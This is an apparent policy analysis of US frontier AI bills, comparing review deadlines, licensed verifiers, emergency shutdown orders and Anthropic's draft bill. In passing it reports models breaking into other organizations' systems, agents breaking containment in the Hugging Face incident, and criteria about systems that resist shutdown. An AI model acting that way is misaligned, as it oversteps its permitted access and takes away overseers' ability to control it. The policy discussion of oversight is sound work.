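The most important detail in the American AI Security Act may be the rule that lets a developer deploy its model if the government misses the review deadline. Without this rule, an understaffed agency could halt releases across the industry by falling behind, and an administration could punish a company it disliked by never finishing the review.

It also gives the agency a way to avoid deciding. Officials who cleared a model would be responsible for the clearance, and those who demanded changes would have to defend them to an angry company. If they let the deadline pass, the model would reach the public without government approval. Customers might still assume that a model released under a mandatory testing law had passed a test.

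The NSA would not need to complete every possible test, which reduces the danger. If it found a serious weakness in the second week, it could recommend a repair and finish the review on that basis. The default would matter most for risks that take a long time to measure. Testers can run a set of hacking challenges in days, but a study of whether a model helps novices do laboratory work needs volunteers and may take months.

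American merger law has a similar deadline. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and then wait, usually for 30 days, and if officials do nothing the deal can go ahead. When officials need longer, companies sometimes withdraw their notice and file it again, which restarts the waiting period. A developer worried about a long list of recommendations might agree to do the same during an NSA review, which could then last more than 60 days. Antitrust officials generally have to persuade a judge to block a merger, whereas the NSA's recommendations would apparently bind a developer without a court's approval.

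A developer could also exploit the deadline. If the review period started as soon as the developer gave the NSA access, it could send incomplete information and wait for the time to run out. Commerce would need to start the period only when the submission was complete, and then keep officials from calling every submission incomplete. It could also require the NSA to publish each missed deadline, which would tell customers which models the government had not finished examining without disclosing anything about the models' capabilities.

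### Sixty days against a seven-week lead

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmark results into a capabilities index. It has put the median time that a model led this index at about 49 days. The longest review under Gottheimer's bill would take 60 days, 11 more than that. If the review delayed one company by 60 days while its rivals released on schedule, at least half of the leading models would be behind a competitor, or one of their own successors, by the time they came out. A 30-day delay would leave the typical model 19 days in the lead.

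That comparison overstates the loss. If every leading developer faced the same review, each would launch later and their order would stay roughly the same. Developers already leave some time between finishing a model and selling it, and the NSA could do its review then. The developer in the example leaves 45 days, so a 60-day review would delay its launch by only 15 days. Some models also lose the lead to a newer model from the same company, which may not consider that a loss.

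Uneven treatment would do more damage. If one company got its answer in 30 days while its closest rival waited 60, the difference would be more than half of a typical lead. Developers would have a strong commercial reason to lobby the NSA about the order and speed of its reviews. A company whose model fell just outside the definition of a covered model would gain the same advantage.

### Private testers, agency staff and China

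Gottheimer argues that private testers can help developers but cannot replace the government, because they lack the capacity and the security clearances. METR's investigators could not get through all their material on the Hugging Face incident without help, which supports his point about capacity. Many private testers do lack clearances today, but the government decides who gets one, and the research centers that the Federation of American Scientists recommends as assessors already have cleared staff. The lack of clearances is a reason for the government to run or supervise classified tests, but a weak reason to exclude outsiders from other tests.

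The government's capacity is also uncertain. At the recent pace of six new models in three months, the NSA would have an average of two reviews under way at once if each took 30 days, and four if each took 60. Modified models would add to the total. The NSA is much larger than the Commerce Department's testing center, but people who can test frontier models are scarce, and developers can pay them far more than the government does. Because of the default, if Congress passed the bill but the government did not hire enough testers, few models might receive the mandatory review.

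The Energy Department may be better prepared for part of the job because it has long experience in national security research and some of the world's most powerful supercomputers. Biometric Update expects civil liberties groups and industry to question why an energy agency, rather than a new independent commission, should control access to the market.

Gottheimer has also asked whether CISA has enough people. Finding that a model can break into water systems does little for a town's water utility unless someone helps it repair its computers. In November, Senate appropriators proposed about $2.68 billion for CISA, roughly $77 million more than the previous year, including more than $60 million to fill critical positions.

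The White House objects to heavy regulation mainly because it could slow American companies and help China. Gottheimer replies that the United States can "win the race the right way". His companion bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would keep Chinese AI off federal devices but would not stop private companies from using Chinese models while they waited for an American one.

The objection is strongest for companies that depend on each launch to pay for the next model. It is weaker for richer companies, since a review before release delays sales but doesn't stop a company from using the model internally or training its successor. Foreign rivals would gain customers during those weeks but might not gain technical ground. They could gain technical ground too if the reviews became much longer, or if developers had to share secrets with an agency that could not protect them.

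Members of Congress may also compete over who writes the law. The House sent Gottheimer's bill to both the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Intelligence Committee. According to Lau and colleagues, some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. Trump would also have to sign the bill, although his order disclaims any mandatory licensing of models.

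### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The furthest-reaching bill in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced in September 2026. According to Crowell & Moring, it would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public. A pause on development would address dangers that arise inside a company, which reviews before release would miss.

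The ban's scope depends on the definition of superintelligence. The bill's criteria include the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured systems without authorization, and to keep running when a human tries to shut the system down. The ban might not apply to any model on sale today if a model had to meet all the criteria, but it could apply to several existing models if one were enough, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have already broken into other organizations' systems.

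The pause would not require a passing mark or a large testing staff, which are the hardest things for the other bills to provide. But developers would have no way to show that a particular model was safe enough to continue. The pause's length would depend on how quickly Congress could create and fund an agency. Opponents could prolong it, or supporters of AI development could rush through a weak agency to end it. If the pause applied only to American companies, the argument about China would be much stronger against it than against a 60-day review.

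Some proposals would let the government stop a model without halting the whole field. Representative Ted Lieu plans to promote a bill under which the homeland security secretary could order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary issue an emergency order against an imminent catastrophic risk. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has also called for the government to have authority to halt deployment of catastrophically risky models.

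### How far the example developer's release could slip

Suppose the American AI Security Act were law and its regulations covered the example developer's model. The company finishes its own tests 45 days before launch and gives the NSA everything it needs the same day. The table uses an assumed 20 days for any changes the NSA recommends.

| Course of the review | Earliest release, counted from submission | Delay past the planned launch |
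|---|---|---|
| The NSA finishes in 30 days and asks for nothing | Day 30 | None |
| The NSA finishes in 30 days and asks for changes | Day 50 | 5 days |
| The NSA takes 60 days and asks for nothing, or misses its extended deadline | Day 60 | 15 days |
| The NSA takes 60 days and asks for changes | Day 80 | 35 days |
| The changes count as a substantial modification and need a second 60-day review | Day 140 | 95 days |

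The company could avoid the 15-day delay by submitting the model about two weeks before finishing its own tests, if the regulations allowed it. Commerce could prevent the worst case in the last row by letting the NSA check only the repairs. Without such a rule, the company would be better off limiting what customers could do with the model than retraining it, even if retraining were safer.

Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the developer would exceed the threshold threefold and would have to give the Energy Department any technical materials it requested. If it did so promptly, it could probably launch on schedule, even with a bad report. If it refused and launched on schedule, the minimum fine for the first 30 days would be $30 million.

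The Sanders-Casar bill could stop both the release and the company's next training run. The developer could not know how long the pause would last, because it would end only when Congress had created the agency.

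## The FRONTIER Act: licensed private verifiers and a federal emergency power

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would have private organizations licensed by the Commerce Department examine the largest developers. The NSA reviews in Gottheimer's bill, by contrast, would work only if the government hired enough people to do them. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, with two more members from each party, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Developers would still run their own tests and decide when to release a model. The commerce secretary could halt a model only over an imminent catastrophic risk.

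The bill grew out of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that the two sponsors published on June 4. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), the draft would have required the largest frontier developers to undergo outside audits twice a year and set penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations. The director of the Commerce Department's testing center would have overseen the scheme. The sponsors then collected comments for seven weeks and reworked the Commerce portions into the FRONTIER Act, according to a press release on Capitol Releases. They kept the requirement for a review at least every six months but dropped the testing center from the text.

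Commentators preferred the bill to its earlier draft. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who had called the draft "net-negative as written" but called its successor "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

### Three tiers of developers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) groups developers into tiers by size, and each tier adds duties to those of the tiers below it. The revenue and spending figures cover the previous 36 months and include affiliated companies.

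| Tier | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents to Commerce within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a frontier AI framework; hire an auditor every year to check compliance; register with Commerce |
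| Very large frontier developer | Also has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Retain a licensed verifier to assess whether the framework and safeguards are adequate |

A transparency report resembles the documents that large developers already publish with their models. It describes the model's intended uses and restrictions, the results of any catastrophic-risk assessment under the developer's framework, and how far outsiders took part. A developer in the lowest tier does not have to have a framework or test its model, so it might have no assessment to report.

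A large developer's framework would have to explain how the company sets risk thresholds, tests its models against them, and uses the results to decide on release and internal use. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for these frameworks and would review them every year. It is unclear how demanding these requirements could be. Most items on the bill's list of framework contents are descriptions of a company's process, so a rule that merely repeated the list would let the company choose almost any threshold. The Under Secretary might go further, for example by requiring a minimum effort to elicit a model's capabilities during testing. But the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office describes the rulemaking power as "narrow", and a company challenging a strict rule in court would probably cite that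 word.

The bill would also make a company's promises binding. A large developer would have to comply with its own framework, and the attorney general could seek an injunction and penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. If a company promised in its framework to withhold a model until its safeguards had passed a stated test, a court could enforce that promise. OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk would be much harder to enforce, so the penalty may encourage companies to write vague frameworks. Companies could also loosen a framework if they published a justification within 30 days, so Anthropic could still have dropped its pledge to pause.

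The yearly compliance auditor must be competent but does not need a license. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The developer must give the auditor access to its records, staff and systems, but it can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The auditor reports whether the developer "substantially complied" with its framework and describes any material deviations. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

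### What a licensed verifier would do

Only the top tier would face an adequacy assessment, which a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) would conduct. An applicant for a license would submit a plan that sets out its tests and methods, how it would keep them up to date, and how it would prescribe repairs. The Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan was adequate. The government would approve the testing methods but not write them, so two licensed verifiers could test the same danger differently.

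A developer that retained a verifier would have to give it access to unredacted records, systems and staff on request. This improves considerably on OpenAI's embedded-assessment pilots, where the company set the limits. The developer could impose only narrow security rules, and the verifier would have to report any material limit on its work. The assessment would also cover models that the developer used only internally.

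The verifier would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes before the government saw it. The developer would have 14 days to describe its repairs, and the verifier would have another seven days to judge whether they were enough. If new information undermined an earlier report, the verifier would have to say so within seven days of reaching that conclusion. The Under Secretary could also demand an extra assessment at any time, for instance after an incident.

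To count as adequate under the bill, safeguards must ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. A verifier might read this as a comparison of expected values. Under that reading, if a model had $20 billion in anticipated benefits and its worst plausible incident would cause $200 billion in damage, it would meet the standard as long as the chance of that incident was below 10%. Few people would accept a nearly 10% chance of such a disaster, especially when the victims might get none of the benefits.

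The bill does not prohibit a verifier from giving disasters extra weight, and the Under Secretary could require it in the minimum rules for assessments. Without such a rule, the result of an assessment would depend heavily on the estimate of benefits, which the developer knows the most about and has a reason to overstate.

An unfavorable assessment would also have limited consequences. The bill would penalize companies for refusing to hire a verifier, denying it access, failing to answer its reports or misrepresenting their response, but not for leaving their safeguards inadequate. The licensing rules must address "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might allow further consequences, but the phrase appears among the provisions on verifiers' own licenses. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes the verifier model and backs the bill, asks above all that the government be able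 to push companies to close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

### The emergency order, step by step

A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary can also act without a referral. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to by helping someone develop or release a weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

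The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, which is broader than the usual meaning of "imminent". A model on sale today that could plausibly help someone cause a billion-dollar cyberattack arguably poses a present risk, even if nobody is planning the attack. A commerce secretary who read the definition that way would have close to a general power over dangerous models. A court might well read it more narrowly, because the section's title and procedures concern emergencies.

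The secretary can first issue a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination. The secretary normally has to warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, but can skip this if the danger is too urgent. The order takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts at most 45 days. It can suspend the model entirely or restrict particular customers, uses or channels, and it can cover training and internal use as well as sales.

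The developer has 10 days to ask for an expedited hearing, and the secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. The secretary must share the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. But the official who issued the order, or a hearing officer whom that official picks, decides the case at this stage. Anthropic prefers requiring the government to get a court order.

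To keep the restrictions in place, the secretary must issue a final order with written findings before the provisional order lapses. The final order lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it for 90 days at a time, any number of times, but each renewal requires a new finding based on current facts.

Except on constitutional grounds, the developer cannot challenge the order in court until then. Only the federal district court in Washington, D.C., can hear the case, and it must set a schedule within ten days. It can overturn the order if the secretary acted arbitrarily or unlawfully, a test that usually favors the government on technical questions. Filing the lawsuit does not suspend the order, so a developer could lose several weeks of sales before any judge considered whether the secretary was right.

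Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and a person who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years. Unless the secretary provided otherwise, an order would also cover modified versions of the model and new models trained substantially on its outputs. It would do little about weights the developer had already published, because it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts with them, not others who had already downloaded the model.

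The section would also limit the president. No federal official could restrict a model in any other way if an imminent catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the reason, and a developer could sue to block such a restriction. This looks like a response to the export letter that took Claude Fable 5 offline. It might not prevent a repeat, because Commerce could say, as it did then, that its concern was foreign military intelligence.

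The same clause could disable the shutdown power in Representative Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act unless Congress amended one of the two bills. It would recognize such a power in another law only if that law expressly referred to the FRONTIER Act's emergency section. The bills also differ in scope. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu's bill applies to systems offered to other people and to incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face break-in began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could reach such a model if the possible harm were large enough.

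### Regulatory markets

In April 2023 Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at the University of Toronto, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. The government would set the objectives, and companies would have to buy regulatory services from licensed private regulators, which would compete to find the best way of meeting those objectives. Hadfield and Clark hoped to avoid the weaknesses of government rules, which lag behind the technology, and of self-regulation, which lacks independence. King traces the bill's verifiers to this proposal.

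The bill adopts much of this design, with one public objective, several possible licensees and a government that can revoke licenses. But Hadfield and Clark had private regulators in mind. An IVO would be closer to an auditor, since it could recommend a repair but not require one.

King expects competition to attract engineers from AI companies, insurance veterans and staff from government safety institutes. He argues that no developer would want a verifier known for being slow or incompetent, or one that charged more. He is probably right, but such a market rewards speed and low prices, and a developer has little commercial reason to prefer the verifier most likely to find fault with it. The Commerce Department's power to revoke licenses is the only strong pressure on verifiers to be rigorous.

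The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied this kind of market in a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. Under that system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figures were typically higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and the plants they audited cut pollution.

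The remedy might work less well for AI, because a judgment about a model is far harder to recheck than a pollution reading. Verifiers would be at least as tempted to be lenient. An auditor in Gujarat could expect someone to check its figure against the chimney's actual emissions, but a lenient AI verifier might never face such a check, because catastrophes are rare and most inadequately protected models will not cause one.

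### Independence, liability and what an audit measures

The bill leaves most of the protection against conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary's regulations, which must cover verifiers' funding, personnel and leadership. Oddly, the bill itself bans financial ties and fees that depend on the result in its section on compliance audits, the lighter audit, but not in its section on IVOs. The Under Secretary could and should add both bans for IVOs by regulation. Even with a fixed fee, a verifier would still want the developer to hire it again.

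Independence is hard to define in such a small field. Engineers who know how frontier models work mostly learned it at the companies that build them, and many still own shares in those companies. The organizations with the most experience of outside testing have recent agreements with OpenAI. The Under Secretary might find nobody competent to license if all of these candidates were excluded, but admitting them freely would leave "independent" with little meaning. A waiting period for former employees and a requirement to sell shares would be a reasonable compromise.

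Utah state representative Doug Fiefia said at a December 1 panel that his colleagues were also considering how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies pick and pay their auditors (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Matt Schruers, head of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, answered that lawmakers must first define what an AI audit measures, and suggested borrowing from established standards bodies.

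Research on auditing suggests that Schruers has a point. Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much confidence they justify, from a time-limited review of one system to continuous verification that could detect a developer's attempts at deception, and they recommend starting with the lower levels. The FRONTIER Act asks for "ongoing" assessment of the largest companies from the beginning. METR's work at OpenAI fell far short of that, as its staff had six days there and far more material than they could read. A verifier with a permanent right of access would do better, but someone would still have to develop much of the method.

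Verifiers would also depend on the records that developers keep. Germer (2026) writes in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. The bill would make companies and verifiers keep assessment reports and supporting materials for five years. It does not expressly require developers to log their own tests as they run them, so a verifier that arrives after training might see only what the company chose to save. The Under Secretary could fix this in the minimum requirements for frameworks.

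The bill would also shield licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. The only exception is death or serious injury that a verifier causes through willful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove with clear and convincing evidence. The argument for the shield is that no small firm could insure itself against billion-dollar claims, so there might be no verifiers without it. But the shield also removes a strong reason for verifiers to be careful.

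The main remaining threat to a verifier would be losing its license. The Under Secretary must revoke the license if models that the verifier approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. A verifier worried about revocation would therefore list every conceivable weakness in its reports. Long lists protect the verifier but make it harder for a developer or an official to see which weakness matters.

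Employees could also be a source of information, but the FRONTIER Act leaves out the June draft's protections for those who report problems. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, notes that the bill still creates a confidential channel for any member of the public to report an incident, so an employee could use it but would have no protection against being fired. Americans for Responsible Innovation raised the same omission in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*.

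### A market with a handful of customers

Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, said the bill focuses on only a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). That limits the burden on the industry, but also the market for verification. Suppose six companies qualified as very large and three verifiers shared them equally. Each verifier would lose half its income from this work if one client left. Revoking one verifier's license would leave two developers to choose a replacement from the remaining two firms, so the Under Secretary might hesitate to do it.

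The bill addresses some of this. It lets verifiers subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists, and it calls for the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, to report every year on the number of verifiers, their capacity and their independence. Verifiers could also sell compliance audits to large developers, which would slightly widen their customer base.

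There may be no verifiers at first. The requirement to retain one starts up to a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first IVO with room for a client. If the licensing rules took the full 180 days and a license followed immediately, a company could have about a year and a half from enactment to retain one. If nobody qualified, or an administration opposed to the law was slow to license anyone, the top tier's main duty would not begin. The yearly compliance audits would start even if no IVO were licensed.

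Much would therefore depend on the Under Secretary, who would license the verifiers. The commerce secretary would choose this person without Senate confirmation, which every other under secretary in the department needs, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. The post suggests that the difference was accidental, because the June draft gave most of these duties to the director of the testing center, whom the secretary also appoints.

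### Companies and models the thresholds miss

A developer reaches the top tier only if it exceeds both the revenue threshold and the spending threshold. King points out that a research company could spend well over $10 billion before it earned anything and still not need a verifier. The gap is wider than he suggests, because the middle tier has the same two-part test. A developer that had spent $15 billion and had no revenue would be a plain frontier developer. If it kept its models for internal use, it would not have to publish a transparency report and would only have to report incidents it had noticed. Such a company might be trying to build something very powerful before selling anything, which is when outside scrutiny would be useful.

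King proposes that crossing either the spending or the revenue threshold should be enough for a company to be covered. This seems right for spending. Revenue alone would bring in established companies with a single large model and a modest AI budget, though probably few of them.

The computing threshold is also flawed because the Under Secretary can raise it above 10^26 operations but cannot lower it, even though the bill requires her or him to consider advances in the efficiency of algorithms and hardware. If such advances halved the computing needed for a given capability each year, a developer could match the example developer's model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations after one year and 0.75 × 10^26 after two. The model built after two years would be just as dangerous but would fall entirely outside the bill.

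The one-way rule presumably reassures companies that an agency will not expand its own authority, but Hawley and Blumenthal's requirement of congressional approval would do the same and still allow the threshold to fall. King would let the Under Secretary adjust the threshold either way, or count a model as frontier if it scored high enough on benchmarks that Commerce designated.

### Trahan's revisions of November 19

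On November 19, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would change the most criticized parts of the original. The government would assign evaluators to developers and could order a company to correct specific failings. The bill would establish an Office of AI Security and let states keep stricter laws of their own. It would also expand incident reporting, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite. Developers would face disclosure rules and audits for recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to develop their own successors largely without people.

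Assigning evaluators to developers deals with the conflict of interest that the Gujarat experiment exposed, but it creates a new risk. An administration could send a friendly evaluator to a favored company and a hostile one to a critic. This is a real worry because officials have already designated one developer a supply chain risk and tried to stop its release. Random assignment among qualified evaluators would remove most of the discretion. Who pays the evaluators matters almost as much, and Kalkar and colleagues' common fund would fit well with assignment.

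Orders to correct specific failings would fill the gap that Fathom identified. The July bill gives the commerce secretary a very strong emergency power but almost no power to address inadequate safeguards that don't create an emergency. Correction orders would let officials require a repair without claiming that a catastrophe was near, so they would have less reason to interpret "imminent" too broadly. Developers will want to know how quickly they could appeal, since a long list of required repairs could delay a launch as effectively as a ban.

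Trahan had not released the bill's text by November 26, according to Broadband Breakfast, so the method of assignment, the deadlines and the appeals remain unsettled. Obernolte, the lead sponsor of the July version, has not signed on to the changes. In his version, companies choose their own verifiers and Commerce can intervene directly only in an emergency. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan may go ahead without him. The new Democratic majority in the House could pass the bill on its own, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, where the party will have at least 56, and Trump could veto it. Republican support will therefore still matter, and Obernolte is the sponsor best placed to bring it.

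The July version will lapse in early January with the other pending bills. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought a combined AI bill could be ready for a House vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

### The example developer under the FRONTIER Act

The example developer belongs in the top tier. Suppose the July bill is fully in force and the developer already has a verifier. The developer finishes its tests on day 0 and plans to launch on day 45. The verifier asks for the results and tests the safeguards by attacking them until day 20. It finds a way around them and concludes that its last favorable report is no longer valid.

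If the verifier does not consider a catastrophe imminent, it must report by day 27. The company must describe its repairs by day 34, and the verifier must give its opinion of them by day 41. The company then has until day 48, three days after the launch, to send both documents to the Under Secretary. Even if the verifier found that the repairs fell short, the company could launch on schedule without breaking any rule in the verification section. The attorney general could go to court over such a launch only if the company's framework promised to withhold a model in these circumstances.

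The process is different if the verifier considers the risk imminent. The table assumes that the secretary gives the company a week to respond before acting and that everyone uses the full time allowed.

| Step | Day |
|---|---|
| The verifier refers the model to the commerce secretary | 23 |
| The secretary serves a provisional order | 30 |
| The company asks for a hearing | 40 |
| The secretary decides after the hearing | 70 |
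| The provisional order lapses, unless a final order replaces it | 75 |
| A final order issued on day 75 lapses, unless the secretary renews it | 165 |

The launch would slip by 30 days if the secretary let the provisional order lapse and by 120 if a final order followed. The company could not ask a court to review the evidence until day 75. Defying the order would cost the company up to $10 million a day, more than its average daily revenue of $7.3 million, and its executives would risk prison.

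The secretary would first need evidence that the attack could do harm on the scale the bill calls catastrophic. A "serious" cyberattack might fall well short of that. The company could also offer to sell the model only to vetted security teams at first, as OpenAI did with Astra, and the secretary could write the order to allow those sales.

Under Trahan's revision, the government could presumably order the company to fix the flaw that the verifier found, without having to show that a catastrophe was imminent. She has not published the deadlines that would determine whether the order could arrive before day 45.

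If the company had earned $4 billion instead of $8 billion, it would be a large developer, with a yearly compliance audit but no verifier, and nobody outside the company would have to attack the safeguards before launch. The secretary could still issue an emergency order. But unless one of the company's quarterly summaries of internal risks fell within the 45 days, the first official notice of the danger could be the transparency report, which the company may publish on the day of the launch.

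## What Anthropic and OpenAI ask Congress to do

Anthropic has circulated a draft bill under which only a federal judge could order a halt to a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could halt one for weeks before a judge looked at the evidence. Anthropic took two models offline in June because of a letter from the Commerce Department. OpenAI has also asked Congress for mandatory rules, but its plan includes no power to stop a release.

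### Anthropic's framework of June 2026

Anthropic (2026) set out its requests in June in the Advanced AI Framework. The rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual threshold, if their AI revenue exceeds $500 million a year or their spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. The spending test would cover a research company with no revenue yet, which the FRONTIER Act's top tiers would miss.

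Developers would have to test for four risks: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a summary of the results, a safety framework, and a risk report at least every six months. They would also publish a description of each significantly more capable or less protected model when they release it. They would have 15 days to report a serious safety incident, compared with 72 hours under the FRONTIER Act.

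Within six months of the law's passage, each developer would also have to engage an independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, test the company's most capable models and publish a review stating whether it disagreed with the company's conclusions. The company could generally restrict what the evaluator published only to protect confidential information. METR had less freedom over what it published in its industry-wide report.

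Anthropic acknowledged that companies might go "evaluator shopping" for a lenient reviewer. It suggested that an agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, and that the industry could pay them from a common fund. The researchers in Gujarat tested similar remedies on pollution auditors, with good results.

Anthropic's options for enforcement would let an agency act if a developer skipped a required report, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite the safeguards. The agency could seek fines, bar the developer from releasing more covered models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict models already on sale. One option would require the agency to go to court for any of these remedies.

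### The draft bill of October

On October 16, Politico reported that Anthropic had shared a draft bill with congressional offices. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess each developer and its models. The developer could pay its evaluator, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of finishing its assessment. Commerce could then ask a federal district judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model. No other federal agency or officer could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. The draft would also override many state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports.

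The draft left out much of what the June framework had suggested to keep evaluators honest. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, it would let evaluators certify themselves and bar Commerce from ever setting standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

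Bullock still called it a "pretty reasonable" bill and preferred its rules on evaluators' access to information to those in the FRONTIER Act. Hashim, who was much more critical, praised its provisions on company security, containment failures and automated research. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the company had added some of these after the summer's incidents. The bill would let a court halt a model that a company used only internally, and would require developers to report any model that broke containment and got into outside systems.

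### The threshold of $1 billion or 50 casualties

A judge could suspend a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of a disaster that would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, according to Business Today.

Cimino said that Anthropic took the threshold from California law, whose definition of "catastrophic risk", reproduced by CounselStack, contains both figures. California uses the definition mainly to specify which dangers a developer must plan for and report on, whereas Anthropic's draft uses the figures to decide when the government may stop a model and also requires the danger to be imminent.

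The thresholds can also miss large combined losses. California counts only the harm from a single incident. If Anthropic also copied that rule, a model that helped 100 criminals steal $50 million each would contribute to $5 billion in losses without reaching the threshold.

No incident that developers have disclosed has caused harm on this scale, as both Business Today and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) point out. A judge might still have been able to act, because the draft's test is what harm a model could foreseeably do, and an incident that causes little damage may show that a model is very dangerous. After the Hugging Face break-in, Commerce could have argued that the same agents might do far worse elsewhere. But it would have struggled to show that such an attack was imminent, especially once OpenAI had tightened its controls.

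Cimino defended the threshold, arguing that it would not shield companies from liability, but he agreed it was probably time to reconsider it. A high threshold makes sense for an order that takes a product away from millions of people, but less so if the government has no milder remedy for inadequate safeguards, such as the correction orders in Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act.

### Why require a judge?

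The argument for involving a judge rests largely on what happened to Anthropic in 2026. The Commerce Department explained little in its June letter, and LawAI, the institute where Bullock works, called the result a "de facto licensing regime". In court, the government would have had to present its evidence.

Anthropic had already clashed with the Defense Department, which wanted to use its models for all lawful purposes. The company refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and in February the department designated it a supply chain risk. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, their Congressional Research Service analysis, that in the company's lawsuits one court permanently barred a key designation, finding constitutional and procedural faults, but an appeals court let another stand. These rulings are good evidence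 that officials can misuse their power over a developer and that judges sometimes stop them. Bullock considers the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, but accepts that the two powers the draft cuts back, emergency shutdowns and rulemaking, are the ones a president hostile to one company could most easily abuse.

The main argument against going through a judge is speed. thezvi argues in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the government should take a dangerous model down first and argue later, because some AI disasters would be irreversible. Cimino compares the draft to workplace safety law, under which the Labor Department must ask a federal court to stop an imminent danger. But as thezvi notes, a court can grant that request without first hearing from the employer. Federal mine inspectors can order miners out of a dangerous mine without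 going to court, and the operator can contest the order afterwards.

Going to a judge need not take long if the law allows emergency orders. The draft's instructions to the judge are a bigger obstacle to halting a model. According to Hashim, the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that a halt would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, objects that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. A judge would probably weigh that anyway, since Commerce would have to prove a catastrophic risk to win. The lack of deference matters more, because a judge without technical staff would have to choose between government experts and a company that knows its own model far better.

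Anthropic's June framework offers a better compromise, in which the agency could impose a remedy in an emergency, but the remedy would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. Congress could, for example, let the commerce secretary halt a model for five days while a judge examined the evidence. That would be fast enough for most dangers from a closed model, and far less open to abuse than the FRONTIER Act's 45-day wait before a court can hear most challenges.

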